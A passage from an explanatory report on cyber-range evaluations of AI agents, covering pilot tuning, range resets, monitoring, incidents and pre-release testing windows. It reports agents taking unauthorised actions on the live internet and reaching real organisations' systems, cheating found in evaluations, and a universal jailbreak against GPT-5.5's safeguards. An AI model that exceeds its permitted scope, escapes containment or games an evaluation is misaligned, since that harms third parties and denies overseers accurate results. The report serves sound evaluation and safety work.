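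### What the pilots cost in time

Five pilots run one after another at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time take 77 hours, or just over three days, and cost about $840 in tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours per pilot, they take nearly nine days.

The real schedule is usually longer, because someone has to read each transcript and change the scaffold before the next pilot. A 15.4-hour pilot that starts at 5 p.m. ends at about 8:30 the next morning, which leaves the team the day to find and fix the fault. At one pilot per night, five pilots run from Monday evening to Saturday morning.

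Evaluators can stop some pilots early. If the transcript shows after two hours that every scan is timing out, they can end the run and fix the time limit. Faults that appear late, such as a bad summary in the tenth hour, take at least that long to find. Evaluators can also run five different versions of the scaffold at once and finish in 15.4 hours, but then they can't use what they learn from one version to improve the others before they run.

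It is quicker to tune on something smaller, or before the new model arrives:

- **Short tasks.** An isolated puzzle can reveal broken tools or unclear instructions within minutes. But an attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens ends before the first summary, so compaction settings could be badly wrong without any puzzle showing it.
- **Part of the range.** Evaluators can save the state of the hosts at, say, step 11 of The Last Ones and start every pilot from there. This suits a model that keeps stalling at that point. The agent starts with a clean record, though, so the pilot doesn't test whether it can still use what it learned in the first ten steps. Loading the record of an earlier attempt would make the test more realistic.
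- **An earlier model.** Tuning can begin weeks ahead if the team uses a model that is already available. GPT-5.6 Sol could have exposed broken tools on Zero Energy, but it never completed the attack, so it could not have shown whether the scaffold worked all the way to the end.

Each shortcut works only if the settings carry over to the full range and the new model. A detailed checklist that keeps a weak model on track may stop a stronger one from trying a better idea, and a newer model may need longer time limits because it starts more ambitious jobs. Evaluators can do most of the tuning with these shortcuts, but they should still run at least one full-length pilot of the new model on the full range.

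### Lucky pilots

Choosing a scaffold by its pilot results makes the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose evaluators try five scaffolds three times each, and every one has a true success rate of 30%. The chance that a given scaffold succeeds in at least two of its three pilots is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

The chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − (1 − 0.216)⁵ ≈ 70%

Even if all five scaffolds are equally mediocre, the evaluators would probably see one succeed two times out of three. On average, the best-scoring one succeeds in 61% of its pilots, twice its true rate.

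The evaluators therefore have to finalize the scaffold before they run the counted attempts. If they added the winner's three pilot attempts to ten new ones, the reported rate would average 37% instead of 30%. If they change the scaffold partway through the counted attempts, the earlier attempts become pilots and the count starts again.

Fresh attempts remove the bias, but the evaluators may still have chosen a worse scaffold. Suppose one of the five scaffolds succeeds 60% of the time and the other four 30%. If the evaluators run three pilots of each and pick the one with the most successes, breaking ties at random, they will choose the best scaffold only 51% of the time. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, but the improvement takes 15 pilots, more than the twelve counted attempts each Astra model had on Zero Energy.

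Counting completed steps helps only to a limited extent. If results vary between attempts with a standard deviation of 8 steps, the averages of two scaffolds with three pilots each would have to differ by about 13 steps for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Pilots are much better for finding clear faults, such as a tool that never works, than for ranking scaffolds that all function. They can also reveal a gap as large as the one between Incalmo and the plain shell.

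Tuning can also leak knowledge of the range into the scaffold. In one *AgentCyberRange* task, the agents compromised a company wiki but did not search it for the passwords they needed next. An evaluator who reads that transcript might add an instruction to search every wiki for passwords, which is sensible general advice but also a hint about this network. When *AgentCyberRange* gave GPT-5.5 specific hints about weaknesses and where to find leaked passwords, the model's success rate on the internal networks rose from 31.7% to 46.3%.

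Fresh attempts on the same range don't correct for this, because the hint is still in the instructions. Evaluators need to tune the agent on one range and run the counted attempts on another, or at least have someone who doesn't know the route check the instructions for hints.

### How much tuning is enough?

Evaluators disagree more about what a trial should measure than about whether tuning matters. Using a standard scaffold for every model makes results easier to compare and takes almost no time to prepare. If a new model outperforms the last one under identical conditions, the scaffold alone can't explain the improvement. When each model has its own scaffold, the comparison also depends on how many days the evaluators spent on each scaffold and how skilled they were.

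The case for tuning is that attackers can keep improving their scaffolds for months after a model's release, and anyone can download Incalmo. A model that fails with a plain shell might succeed with better tools, so failure without tuning is weak evidence that the model is safe to release. Singer and colleagues' results support this concern, at least for the models of 2025.

A standard scaffold may also suit some models better than others. AISI estimates that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. Because AISI did little elicitation for the open models, the true gap may be a little shorter.

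When evaluators are deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the tuned result matters more, because missing an ability would do more harm than an imperfect comparison. The standard scaffold is more useful for tracking progress over several years. Evaluators with enough time can get both results by running the standard scaffold first, counting those attempts towards the comparison, and then using the transcripts to improve the tuned version. This saves some pilot runs, provided that the evaluators commit beforehand to reporting both results and run fresh attempts for the tuned one.

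Even then, no fixed number of pilots guarantees that the agent is performing at its best. Evaluators can reasonably stop when the transcripts no longer show faults that changes to the scaffold could fix and the last few changes haven't helped the agent get further. If they run out of time first, they should report how many pilots they ran and which faults remained. Help Net Security and Engadget don't mention how many pilots preceded the Zero Energy attempts, so readers can't tell from their accounts how much tuning the success rates required.

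## What has to happen between attempts and after them?

Once the scaffold is final, every counted attempt has to start from the same network in the same condition. Without a reset, one agent's changes would carry over to the next attempt.

Some of the changes make the range harder. An agent may change an administrator's password, so the old one saved in a forgotten file no longer works. Repeated wrong guesses can lock an account, and a failed exploit can crash the only service the attack can go through. Other changes make the range easier. The next agent may find working tools, an open connection to an inner host, or a file of passwords the last agent stole.

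Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of permanently breaking something the attack needs. Without resets, the range would have only a 31% chance of still being intact for the twelfth attempt. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would average about 30% over the twelve attempts. The confidence intervals calculated earlier would not account for this.

Agents can also pick up traces from outside the target hosts. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* defines a sandbox as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This suggests that evaluators should also clear logs and shared storage, although the test wasn't a range trial.

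Resetting the hosts can't remove anything an agent has left on the public internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on a set of trials with internet access, found that later agents had reused material an earlier one had left online. Those attempts were therefore not independent.

### Snapshots, rebuilds and spare copies

Reverting to snapshots is usually the quickest way to reset a range. A snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's disk, and sometimes its memory, at one moment. Evaluators take a snapshot of every host before the first attempt and restore them all after each attempt.

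Testers need to restore all the hosts together, from snapshots taken at the same time. Each Windows machine on an Active Directory network uses its own password to log in to the central servers, and changes it every 30 days by default. If a machine and its server are restored from different times, their passwords may no longer match. Their clocks also have to be close, because the usual login system rejects requests by default when they differ by more than five minutes.

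Rebuilding from code takes longer, but nothing from the last attempt can survive because a program installs and configures every machine from scratch. Happe and Cito (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that rebuilding Game of Active Directory, a public practice network with five Windows machines, takes two to three hours. They advise doing this after every run because their agent's actions are invasive and destructive. They ran five model configurations six times each, with a limit of two hours per run. Rebuilding after each of these 30 runs would have taken 60–90 hours, compared with at most about 60 hours of testing.

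A rebuild doesn't always produce the same network. While Happe and Cito were working, Microsoft stopped offering a database tool that the installation needed, so the two had to remove it from the instructions. The tool probably didn't matter for the attack, but a new version of a vulnerable service could close an attack route without anyone noticing.

Evaluators can avoid such changes by saving the finished machines, though software licences may limit how long the saved machines remain usable. Game of Active Directory runs on Microsoft trial licences that last 180 days, so its developers can't distribute ready-made machines. An evaluator who wants to compare models on an identical network over several years needs permanent licences.

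The third option is to keep spare copies ready. When an attempt ends, evaluators delete its copy and start the next attempt on a fresh one. The rebuild still takes two or three hours, but it happens while other attempts are running. If attempts took 15.4 hours and rebuilds took 2.5 hours, one spare could serve six running copies as long as the attempts finished at different times. If they all finished together, each would need its own spare to avoid a wait.

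How much time resets add depends mainly on how long the attempts last. Of the three values below, only the rebuild time comes from a published figure, and the other two are assumptions.

| Reset | Time | Added to a 2-hour attempt | Added to a 15.4-hour attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from code | 2.5 hours | 125% | 16% |
| Revert to snapshots | 10 minutes | 8% | 1% |
| Switch to a spare copy | 1 minute | 1% | 0.1% |

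For attempts as long as those on Zero Energy, even the slowest method adds only about a sixth to the running time. Evaluators could reasonably build the range from code once, take snapshots, revert to them between attempts and rebuild only when they change the design.

*AgentCyberRange* uses software called CAGE to deploy each range in an isolated environment, give the agent its entry point and automatically reset the task between runs. Testing six systems three times on each of eight networks takes 144 attempts, too many to reset by hand. The developers wrote CAGE partly because existing evaluation software had little support for deploying several targets at once.

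### What each copy needs

Even a small Windows network takes up most of a powerful desktop computer's memory. Happe and Cito advise about 64 GB of memory (48 GB at minimum) and roughly 190 GB of disk space for one copy of Game of Active Directory. Their computer had 192 GB of memory, enough for three copies at the advised size. Twelve copies would need 768 GB of memory and about 2.3 TB of disk space.

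The five Windows machines together used 20 GB of memory and 103 GB of disk. The Linux machine from which the agent attacks had another 16 GB of memory, and its disk had grown to about 80 GB after several runs, which suggests it kept files from one run to the next. Evaluators therefore have to reset the agent's own machine as well as the targets, or a new agent may find notes left by an earlier one.

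At the same 4 GB per Windows machine, a range with 20 hosts, like The Last Ones, would need about 96 GB of memory including the attacking machine, and ten copies would need nearly a terabyte. This is a rough estimate, since a file server and an office computer need different amounts.

When several copies of a range run at once, memory is likely to run out before disk space. Most virtualization software can keep one base disk and store only each copy's changes, but each running host still needs its own memory.

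Ranges built on virtual machines are easier to copy and reset than ones built on physical hardware, but virtualization can also change what the agent faces. On Zero Energy, for example, AISI had to switch off Windows protections, and physical hardware might have allowed a more faithful test.

### Checking the range before each attempt

Evaluators need to check that a reset has worked, because a large range has many parts that can fail. If each host has a 99% chance of coming back correctly, all 20 hosts in a range will come back correctly only 82% of the time. About two of twelve attempts would then start on a faulty network, and the evaluators might record the resulting failures as limits of the model.

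A basic health check confirms that every host is running, the services respond, the clocks agree and the accounts are unlocked. It should also confirm that connections that should fail do fail. A router that blocks too little spoils an attempt just as one that blocks too much does, but it is unlikely to make a service look broken.

On a range with a planned route, evaluators can also run a scripted solution, a program that carries out the whole attack. If it reaches the objective, the range is solvable. The script changes passwords and leaves files too, so evaluators have to reset the range afterwards or run the script on a separate copy. Running it before every attempt may be excessive for snapshots that have already proved reliable. Evaluators could instead run it after each rebuild and use the basic check in between.

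Zero Energy has no planned route, so AISI had no known solution to run before the first model succeeded. Until then, evaluators could only test whether each part behaved as designed. Once an agent has succeeded, they can turn its commands into a script and use it to check later copies of the range, as long as the commands don't depend on a fault the evaluators intend to fix.

The agent's instructions need checking as well. In some of the trials covered by AISI's incident report, a badly configured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. A prompt like that makes the attempt a poor test even if the network works perfectly. AISI has since said it will add checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

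### When an attempt breaks

Evaluators have to decide how to count an attempt that breaks, like the one GPT-6 Astra lost on Zero Energy. Excluding that attempt gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 72–100% for the success rate, and counting it as a failure gives 62–99.8%.

Excluding an attempt affected by a fault is defensible if the fault was unrelated to the agent and no more likely to affect a failing attempt than a succeeding one. A power cut that stops every attempt at the same moment, an hour after they all started, would be a clear case.

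Counting the attempt as a failure is defensible if the agent caused the fault, for example by crashing a server it needed, because an attacker who did that on a real network would also have failed. It also makes sense when nobody can establish the cause and the evaluators want a minimum estimate. In a safety test, though, a low estimate is not cautious, because it makes the model look less dangerous. AISI's counts make it possible to publish both figures here, so readers can choose between them.

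Faults affect long attempts more often, so excluding broken attempts or counting them as failures can give the wrong success rate. For example, an agent might succeed in half its attempts when nothing breaks, with successes lasting 15 hours and failures 45. If the equipment breaks once every 100 hours on average, about 14% of the would-be successes and 36% of the would-be failures would break before they finished. Excluding the broken attempts would give a success rate of 57%, while counting them as failures would give 43%.

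Evaluators can get closer to the true rate by using what they know about the broken attempt. If it had run for 20 hours without success, they can compare it with the others that were still unsuccessful at that point. In an invented set of ten attempts, four succeed within 20 hours and one breaks at hour 20. Of the five still running, two succeed later and three fail. The broken attempt therefore counts as two-fifths of a success:

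(4 + 2 + 2/5) ÷ 10 = 64%

Excluding the broken attempt would give a success rate of 67%, and counting it as a failure would give 60%. The Kaplan–Meier method instead assumes that the broken attempt was as likely to succeed as those still running when it broke, which would be wrong if the agent had already crashed half the network.

Running a replacement attempt is simpler when there is time. A replacement for GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $429 in tokens and taken nearly two days at the median. A twelfth success would have raised the lower limit of the interval only from 72% to 74%, so AISI lost little by not running one. Losing an attempt would matter far more if only three were planned.

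The evaluators should write the rule down before they start, and someone who doesn't know how far the agent got should apply it. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a fault "unrelated" when the attempt was going badly and to rescue the attempt when it was going well.

### When the whole range is wrong

More attempts can't correct a fault that affects all of them. The misconfigured router on Zero Energy made the starting point easier, and Mathur quotes AISI as calling it "a position of assumed compromise". Another hundred attempts would only have given a more precise success rate from that easier starting point.

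With the outward-facing hosts in the way, as AISI intended, the success rate would have been

chance of getting past the outer hosts × chance of reaching the objective from there

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes are evidence only about the second part. If the model had a 60% chance of getting past the outer hosts, it would succeed in only 60% of attempts on the intended range even if it never failed afterwards. A very low chance seems unlikely given what the model did inside the network, but the published counts can't rule it out.

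The misconfiguration weakens some results more than others. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures are stronger evidence of its limits, because it couldn't finish even the easier version. The comparison between the models also remains fair if they all started from the same position. A crashed service would instead make failures hard to interpret and successes more impressive.

Correcting the result requires repairing the range and running new attempts. Repeating all 24 Astra attempts at the median prices would cost roughly $7,200 in tokens. AISI would also need the developer's cooperation to run the models again with their safeguards disabled. Evaluators could save some time by testing the missing stage separately and stopping each attempt once the agent controls an outer host. However, that wouldn't show whether the agent could continue equally well from that host.

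Evaluators may find such a fault early if they run one complete attempt and read its transcript before starting the rest. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this would have delayed the other eleven attempts by about 15 hours plus the time to read the transcript. Starting all twelve at once avoids that delay, but a fault in the range would waste the whole batch. A full-length pilot of an earlier model could also expose the fault, as long as that model gets far enough to reach it.

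AI models may also help with the search. AISI reported in July 2026 that its engineers had used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform. Evaluators could do the same with a range before the model they want to test arrives.

### Reading what the agents did

Confirming that an agent reached the objective on Zero Energy takes very little time, because a program can compare the password hash the agent supplies with the real one. *AgentCyberRange* also checks claims of success automatically by looking for evidence on the system itself.

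Finding out how the agent succeeded takes much longer. The agent may have found a password left by an earlier attempt, exploited a fault in the test equipment or broken a rule. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

If a range has a planned route, reviewers can compare the agent's steps with it. An unplanned route isn't necessarily cheating, since real attackers also use weaknesses that nobody intended. Reviewers have to judge whether the weakness could exist on a real network or exists only because of how the evaluators built the test. Every route on Zero Energy was unplanned, so reviewers had to judge all of them this way.

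Evaluators also need to decide how to count runs in which the agent breaks the rules. An agent that reaches the objective by going outside the permitted scope hasn't solved the task they set, but it has shown an ability that matters for safety. Reporting these runs separately keeps them out of the success rate while still disclosing them.

Reading every transcript in full would take too long. At the earlier estimate of 50 hours for one long attempt, twelve attempts would need 600 hours. If a program selected the 2% of the text most likely to matter, three people could read it in half a day, or 12 hours in total. Besides Transect, AISI has released a tool called Inspect Scout for this kind of analysis.

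Reading a few transcripts at random isn't enough. AISI's incident report covers 122 attempts, 10 of which contained actions outside the permitted scope. A reviewer who read 12 transcripts at random would have had a 34% chance of missing all ten. Anthropic's Mythos 5 made 43 of the attempts and accounted for nine of the ten, a rate of 21% compared with 8% overall. Reviewers who have to sample should therefore take some transcripts from every model.

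AISI scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts examine them by hand. A scan can miss behaviour that nobody has thought to search for, and it can flag harmless commands. Reviewers can estimate how much a scan misses by reading in full a few transcripts that it did not flag. Someone outside the team that built the range is more likely to question a route that the builders take for granted. AISI also planned to have METR review the incident independently.

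### AISI's July incident and the new controls

The 122 attempts involved seven models on two ranges, with internet access that AISI had deliberately allowed. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of the attempts took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm. On 28 July, it ended all the attempts and isolated the machines within about an hour of the first alert. OpenAI repeats this account in its own description of the incident.

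The length of the pause that followed is unclear. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models, but its report gives no date for resuming. On 28 September, it published results from simulations with GPT-6 Astra, so it was running some tests again within two months. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI had resumed testing frontier models by 12 October, but links the interruption to US restrictions on foreign testers, not to the incident. Anthropic separately paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks.

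A pause like this takes more time than the attempts it interrupts. AISI spent the following hours and days reviewing the full set of runs, and on 23 October, almost three months later, it published a further analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. Evaluators can't plan for an incident of that size in every campaign, but a serious one is likely to use up whatever time they have left with a model.

In its incident report, AISI promised tighter network controls and monitoring that can flag or block actions during an attempt. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. During the offline Zero Energy trials in November, AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the test's limits, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report.

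With offline testing, more of the work happens before the attempts, because evaluators have to install the tools and documentation that an agent might otherwise download. If they find during a pilot that something is missing, they have to add it to the starting snapshot, rerun the health check and possibly repeat the pilot. But every agent then starts with the same resources, and nothing an agent leaves behind can reach a later attempt through a public website.

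Live monitoring needs people who can respond at any hour. Twelve attempts of 15.4 hours each, run one after another, would need more than a week of day and night cover. Running them all at once would shorten this, but the people on duty would have twelve agents to watch. Automatic monitoring lets them stay on call instead of reading the agents' output as it appears.

Monitoring can also end attempts by mistake. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a program that watches for efforts to leave a test environment. The program blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. The illustrative agent from earlier sections issues about 1,050 commands in an attempt of 73 million tokens. A monitor that wrongly flagged one command in 10,000 would end 10% of such attempts, and one that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would end 65%.

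Like equipment faults, these false alarms would affect long attempts most, so evaluators need a rule for counting them too. Evaluators could avoid losing an attempt by pausing it until a person has checked the alert, but the pause could last all night if nobody is on duty. On Zero Energy, 23 of the 24 Astra attempts finished and the other stopped because of an infrastructure problem, which suggests that monitoring doesn't have to end many attempts.

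Developers may add their own checks. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI planned to review higher-risk outside tests, including requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping an attempt. Testers can settle most of this with the developer before they receive a model, but changing the range or the network rules during the trial might need another approval.

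## How long do outside testers have a model before release?

Outside testers usually have a new model for three working days to four weeks before its release, based on the periods that testers and developers have published. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The non-profit METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists most of the published test lengths, quoting testers' reports and system cards (the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests). miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and checked only some of the entries. The list also omits tests whose length nobody disclosed, so it may not reflect usual practice.

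A tester can have access to a model for longer than it spends testing. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. It is unclear from public accounts whether METR kept its access until the release, but if it did, the access window was 28 days.

Many testers also receive a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development) instead of the version the developer releases. A dash in the table means that miclchen gives no detail about the version.

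| Model and release | Tester | Published time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days of access before tests ended | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks of tests | – |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of tests | Pre-release checkpoint |
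| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access from 7 days before release | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks of tests | Pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days of tests | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One-week window, with at least 2–3 days of attempts to break safeguards | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – |
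| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One-week window | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Access from 12 days before release, but less time for tests | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days of tests | Two checkpoints, content filters off |

Some of the figures conflict. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini, while METR's report gives three weeks. Both could be right if OpenAI counted working days. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, reports in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that the longest continuous access OpenAI had given an outside tester was more than two weeks and at most three. But METR says it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The institute may have counted only the three weeks METR spent on its evaluation.

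### From months to days

Testing programmes used to start much earlier. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its launch. For GPT-4o, outside testers worked with successive versions from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the May launch, until late June. OpenAI didn't say how long any one tester had access to either model.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relates the cut to concerns that OpenAI was moving too fast without proper safeguards.

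That comparison may exaggerate the change, because the six months could describe the whole GPT-4 programme, while the week could describe a single tester's access. But some testers did have very short windows by then. METR had o1-preview for only six days before its evaluations ended in September 2024. In February 2025, it received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model.

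OpenAI then gave METR more time, three weeks for o3 and four for GPT-5. Three weeks was still less than METR wanted. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's statement that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds. METR expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. In a range trial, testing only with simple scaffolds could seriously understate a model's ability, since Sonnet 4 broke into many more networks with Incalmo than with a plain shell.

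### The windows of 2026

Testers have published far more about the results of their 2026 cyber tests than about how long they had the models. AISI doesn't say when it got access to Mythos Preview, though it notes that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

OpenAI's announcements give a rough upper limit on how long outside testers had GPT-6 Astra before release. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day of the release. If outside testing began only after the August announcement, testers had at most 27 days, including 18 full weekdays. Any tester who already had an earlier checkpoint would have had longer.

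In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi names AISI and Irregular as the outside cyber testers for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI ran its Zero Energy trials of the model over four days in November, but it may have had access before or after those dates.

The 2026 testing windows with published lengths were short. AISI had Opus 4.6 for three working days, the shortest window in the table, and miclchen doesn't say what AISI tested in that time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model ten days after the second checkpoint. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the necessary experiments.

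Apollo's decision is the clearest case of a short testing window leaving a tester with no formal result. A tester with too little time could instead publish results from whatever tests it had managed to run, but readers might take a shallow test that found nothing as evidence of safety.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Only six of those eight days were weekdays, as the period included the Easter weekend. SecureBio still got results on both checkpoints, partly because it used existing question sets. It said the model performed strongly on longer tasks in which it works as an agent, but that these results were less conclusive.

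### Whether the safeguards are off

A tester can lose time to refusals even after the developer has switched off the safety filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. This is because developers also train the model itself to refuse. To measure what a model can do, testers therefore often need a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse.

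According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the biological content filters were off throughout SecureBio's assessment, but the model refused so often on one set of agent tasks that SecureBio could do only limited analysis of the results. CAISI received both a checkpoint representative of the launch version and one with reduced refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio had a helpful-only checkpoint as well as an ordinary pre-release one.

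By November 2025, OpenAI had given outside testers unfiltered and helpful-only access, according to the Future of Life Institute. Such access matters more in a range trial than in a question set, because testers can identify and leave out a refused question in seconds, while a refusal ten hours into an attempt can waste most of a day.

### Why the windows are short

The final version of a model exists only shortly before its release, so developers can give testers either that version for a few days or an early checkpoint for longer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the last 20 business days before release that the tested version no longer represents the released one.

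OpenAI says it has provided early checkpoints for independent evaluations since GPT-4. Testers can start on these and then repeat part of the work on the final version. SecureBio found that the GPT-5.5 checkpoints it tested differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to rerun its evaluations.

Range trials are harder to repeat than question sets. Suppose an agent succeeds in five of ten attempts with an early checkpoint, and the testers have time for only three attempts with the final version. Even three successes wouldn't show that the model had improved (Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.23), and three failures would be just as inconclusive. A short rerun can reveal a serious problem with the final version, but it can't show that the earlier success rate still applies.

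Launch dates and staffing are more ordinary reasons for short windows. Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer's employees must oversee the tests for every extra week, which may also delay the release. They suggest that standard terms and a dedicated liaison would reduce the work. Both would help most before the window opens, while the tester and developer are negotiating access.

Developers also worry that outside testers could leak details of a model or its safeguards, and a helpful-only version would be valuable to an attacker. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it would give outside partners recommended security controls for higher-risk tests. It was also pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its own stricter requirements. Testers who have to add such controls to a range after they receive the model have less time to test it.

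Charnock and colleagues think existing technical and legal safeguards can manage most of these risks. For example, the developer can keep the model on its own servers and let testers use it through a controlled interface. This protects the model from theft but doesn't stop an agent from leaving a badly isolated range.

They also suggest that developers who can't give testers more time could give them deeper access. For example, a tester who can see the probability the model assigned to each possible word can estimate its performance from fewer samples. This works well for questions with short answers, but it would probably help much less on a range, where success depends on hundreds of commands and on how the network responds to each one.

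### Testing after the release

Testing can continue after release. According to OpenAI, CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, and used that time to understand how the system was built. It later looked for security weaknesses in the released product.

Testing after release can find faults that the developer can still repair, but the results come too late for the release decision. The public version may also be harder to test. Charnock and colleagues note that its safeguards can hide what the model can do and that usage limits can prevent testers from collecting enough results. Testers can avoid both problems only if the developer keeps their special access open after the launch.

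Later testing is more valuable when a release is staged, because testers can continue while only a small group of vetted organisations has access to the model. teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access* describes such a case from June 2026, in which OpenAI planned further testing with its partners and expected to release the model more broadly in the following weeks. Those weeks could have been long enough to complete a range trial in time for its results to affect the public release.

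### How a window shrinks

A fault in the supplied model can prevent a skilled tester from running a test. AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that got past the model's cyber safeguards on every malicious request tested. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

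Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI said its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. That is some evidence, but AISI had just broken an earlier configuration in less than a working day, so it mattered that AISI could not repeat the test. A few more days might have been enough to correct the configuration.

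Testers also lose time when a second model or checkpoint arrives partway through. METR received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and finished evaluating both on 9 September, so it had 12 days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview. SecureBio had eight days for two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. If it had tested them one at a time and split the weekdays equally, each would have had three weekdays.

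A new checkpoint is particularly disruptive for range trials because attempts by different versions shouldn't be combined into one success rate, which may not describe either version. If the second version arrives after five of ten planned attempts, the testers can finish the ten with the old version or start again with the new one.

Outside testers may not be able to use the last days of a testing window, because the developer needs time before release to understand their findings and change the model or its safeguards. METR's evaluations of the o1 models ended three days before the models' release, and METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its launch.

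Short notice also leaves testers less time to prepare. An evaluator who learns of a model only when it arrives can't reserve machines or keep experts free for it in advance. Anthropic described AISI's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as involving "fairly short notice" and "very rapid turnaround". AISI had seven days before that release, five of them weekdays.

Preparing a public report takes more time, though testers can do this after the release. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post before it was published. Developers have a legitimate reason to check for confidential information, but requiring their approval also gives them some control over what the public learns, including whether the tester had enough time.

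### When a developer halts the tests

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026 while it tightened its containment and monitoring. The pause lasted several weeks, longer than most of the testing windows in the table.

Anthropic found that Claude models reached the live systems of three organisations during its cyber tests. The three incidents came from 141,006 runs, or about one in every 47,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment and a misunderstanding with Irregular, which had left the test systems connected to the internet.

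An average of one in 47,000 may make such incidents look rarer than they are in long trials on cyber ranges. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 attempts when it deliberately gave agents internet access. The risk depends on the model, the task and how well the network is isolated, so a developer may reasonably stop one type of test and let others continue. But outside testers can't make up the lost time unless the developer also delays the release.

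Anthropic later released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. The decision caused concern within AISI and the government. Neither Anthropic nor AISI has said whether AISI would receive the model later.

The reason is unclear. Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to selected US organisations, but Ticong notes that the company had restricted Mythos 5 similarly and still let AISI test it. The July incident with Mythos 5 may have influenced the decision, though neither side has confirmed this.

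AISI could have tested the publicly available Fable 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity work that Mythos 5.1 allows, so its failures on a range could reflect the safeguards instead of the model's limits. Testing after release would also be too late to change the safeguards in place at launch.

### What rules and pledges ask for

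The most specific figure for testers' time is 20 business days, from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Charnock and colleagues say the Code requires developers who sign it to give evaluators this much time.

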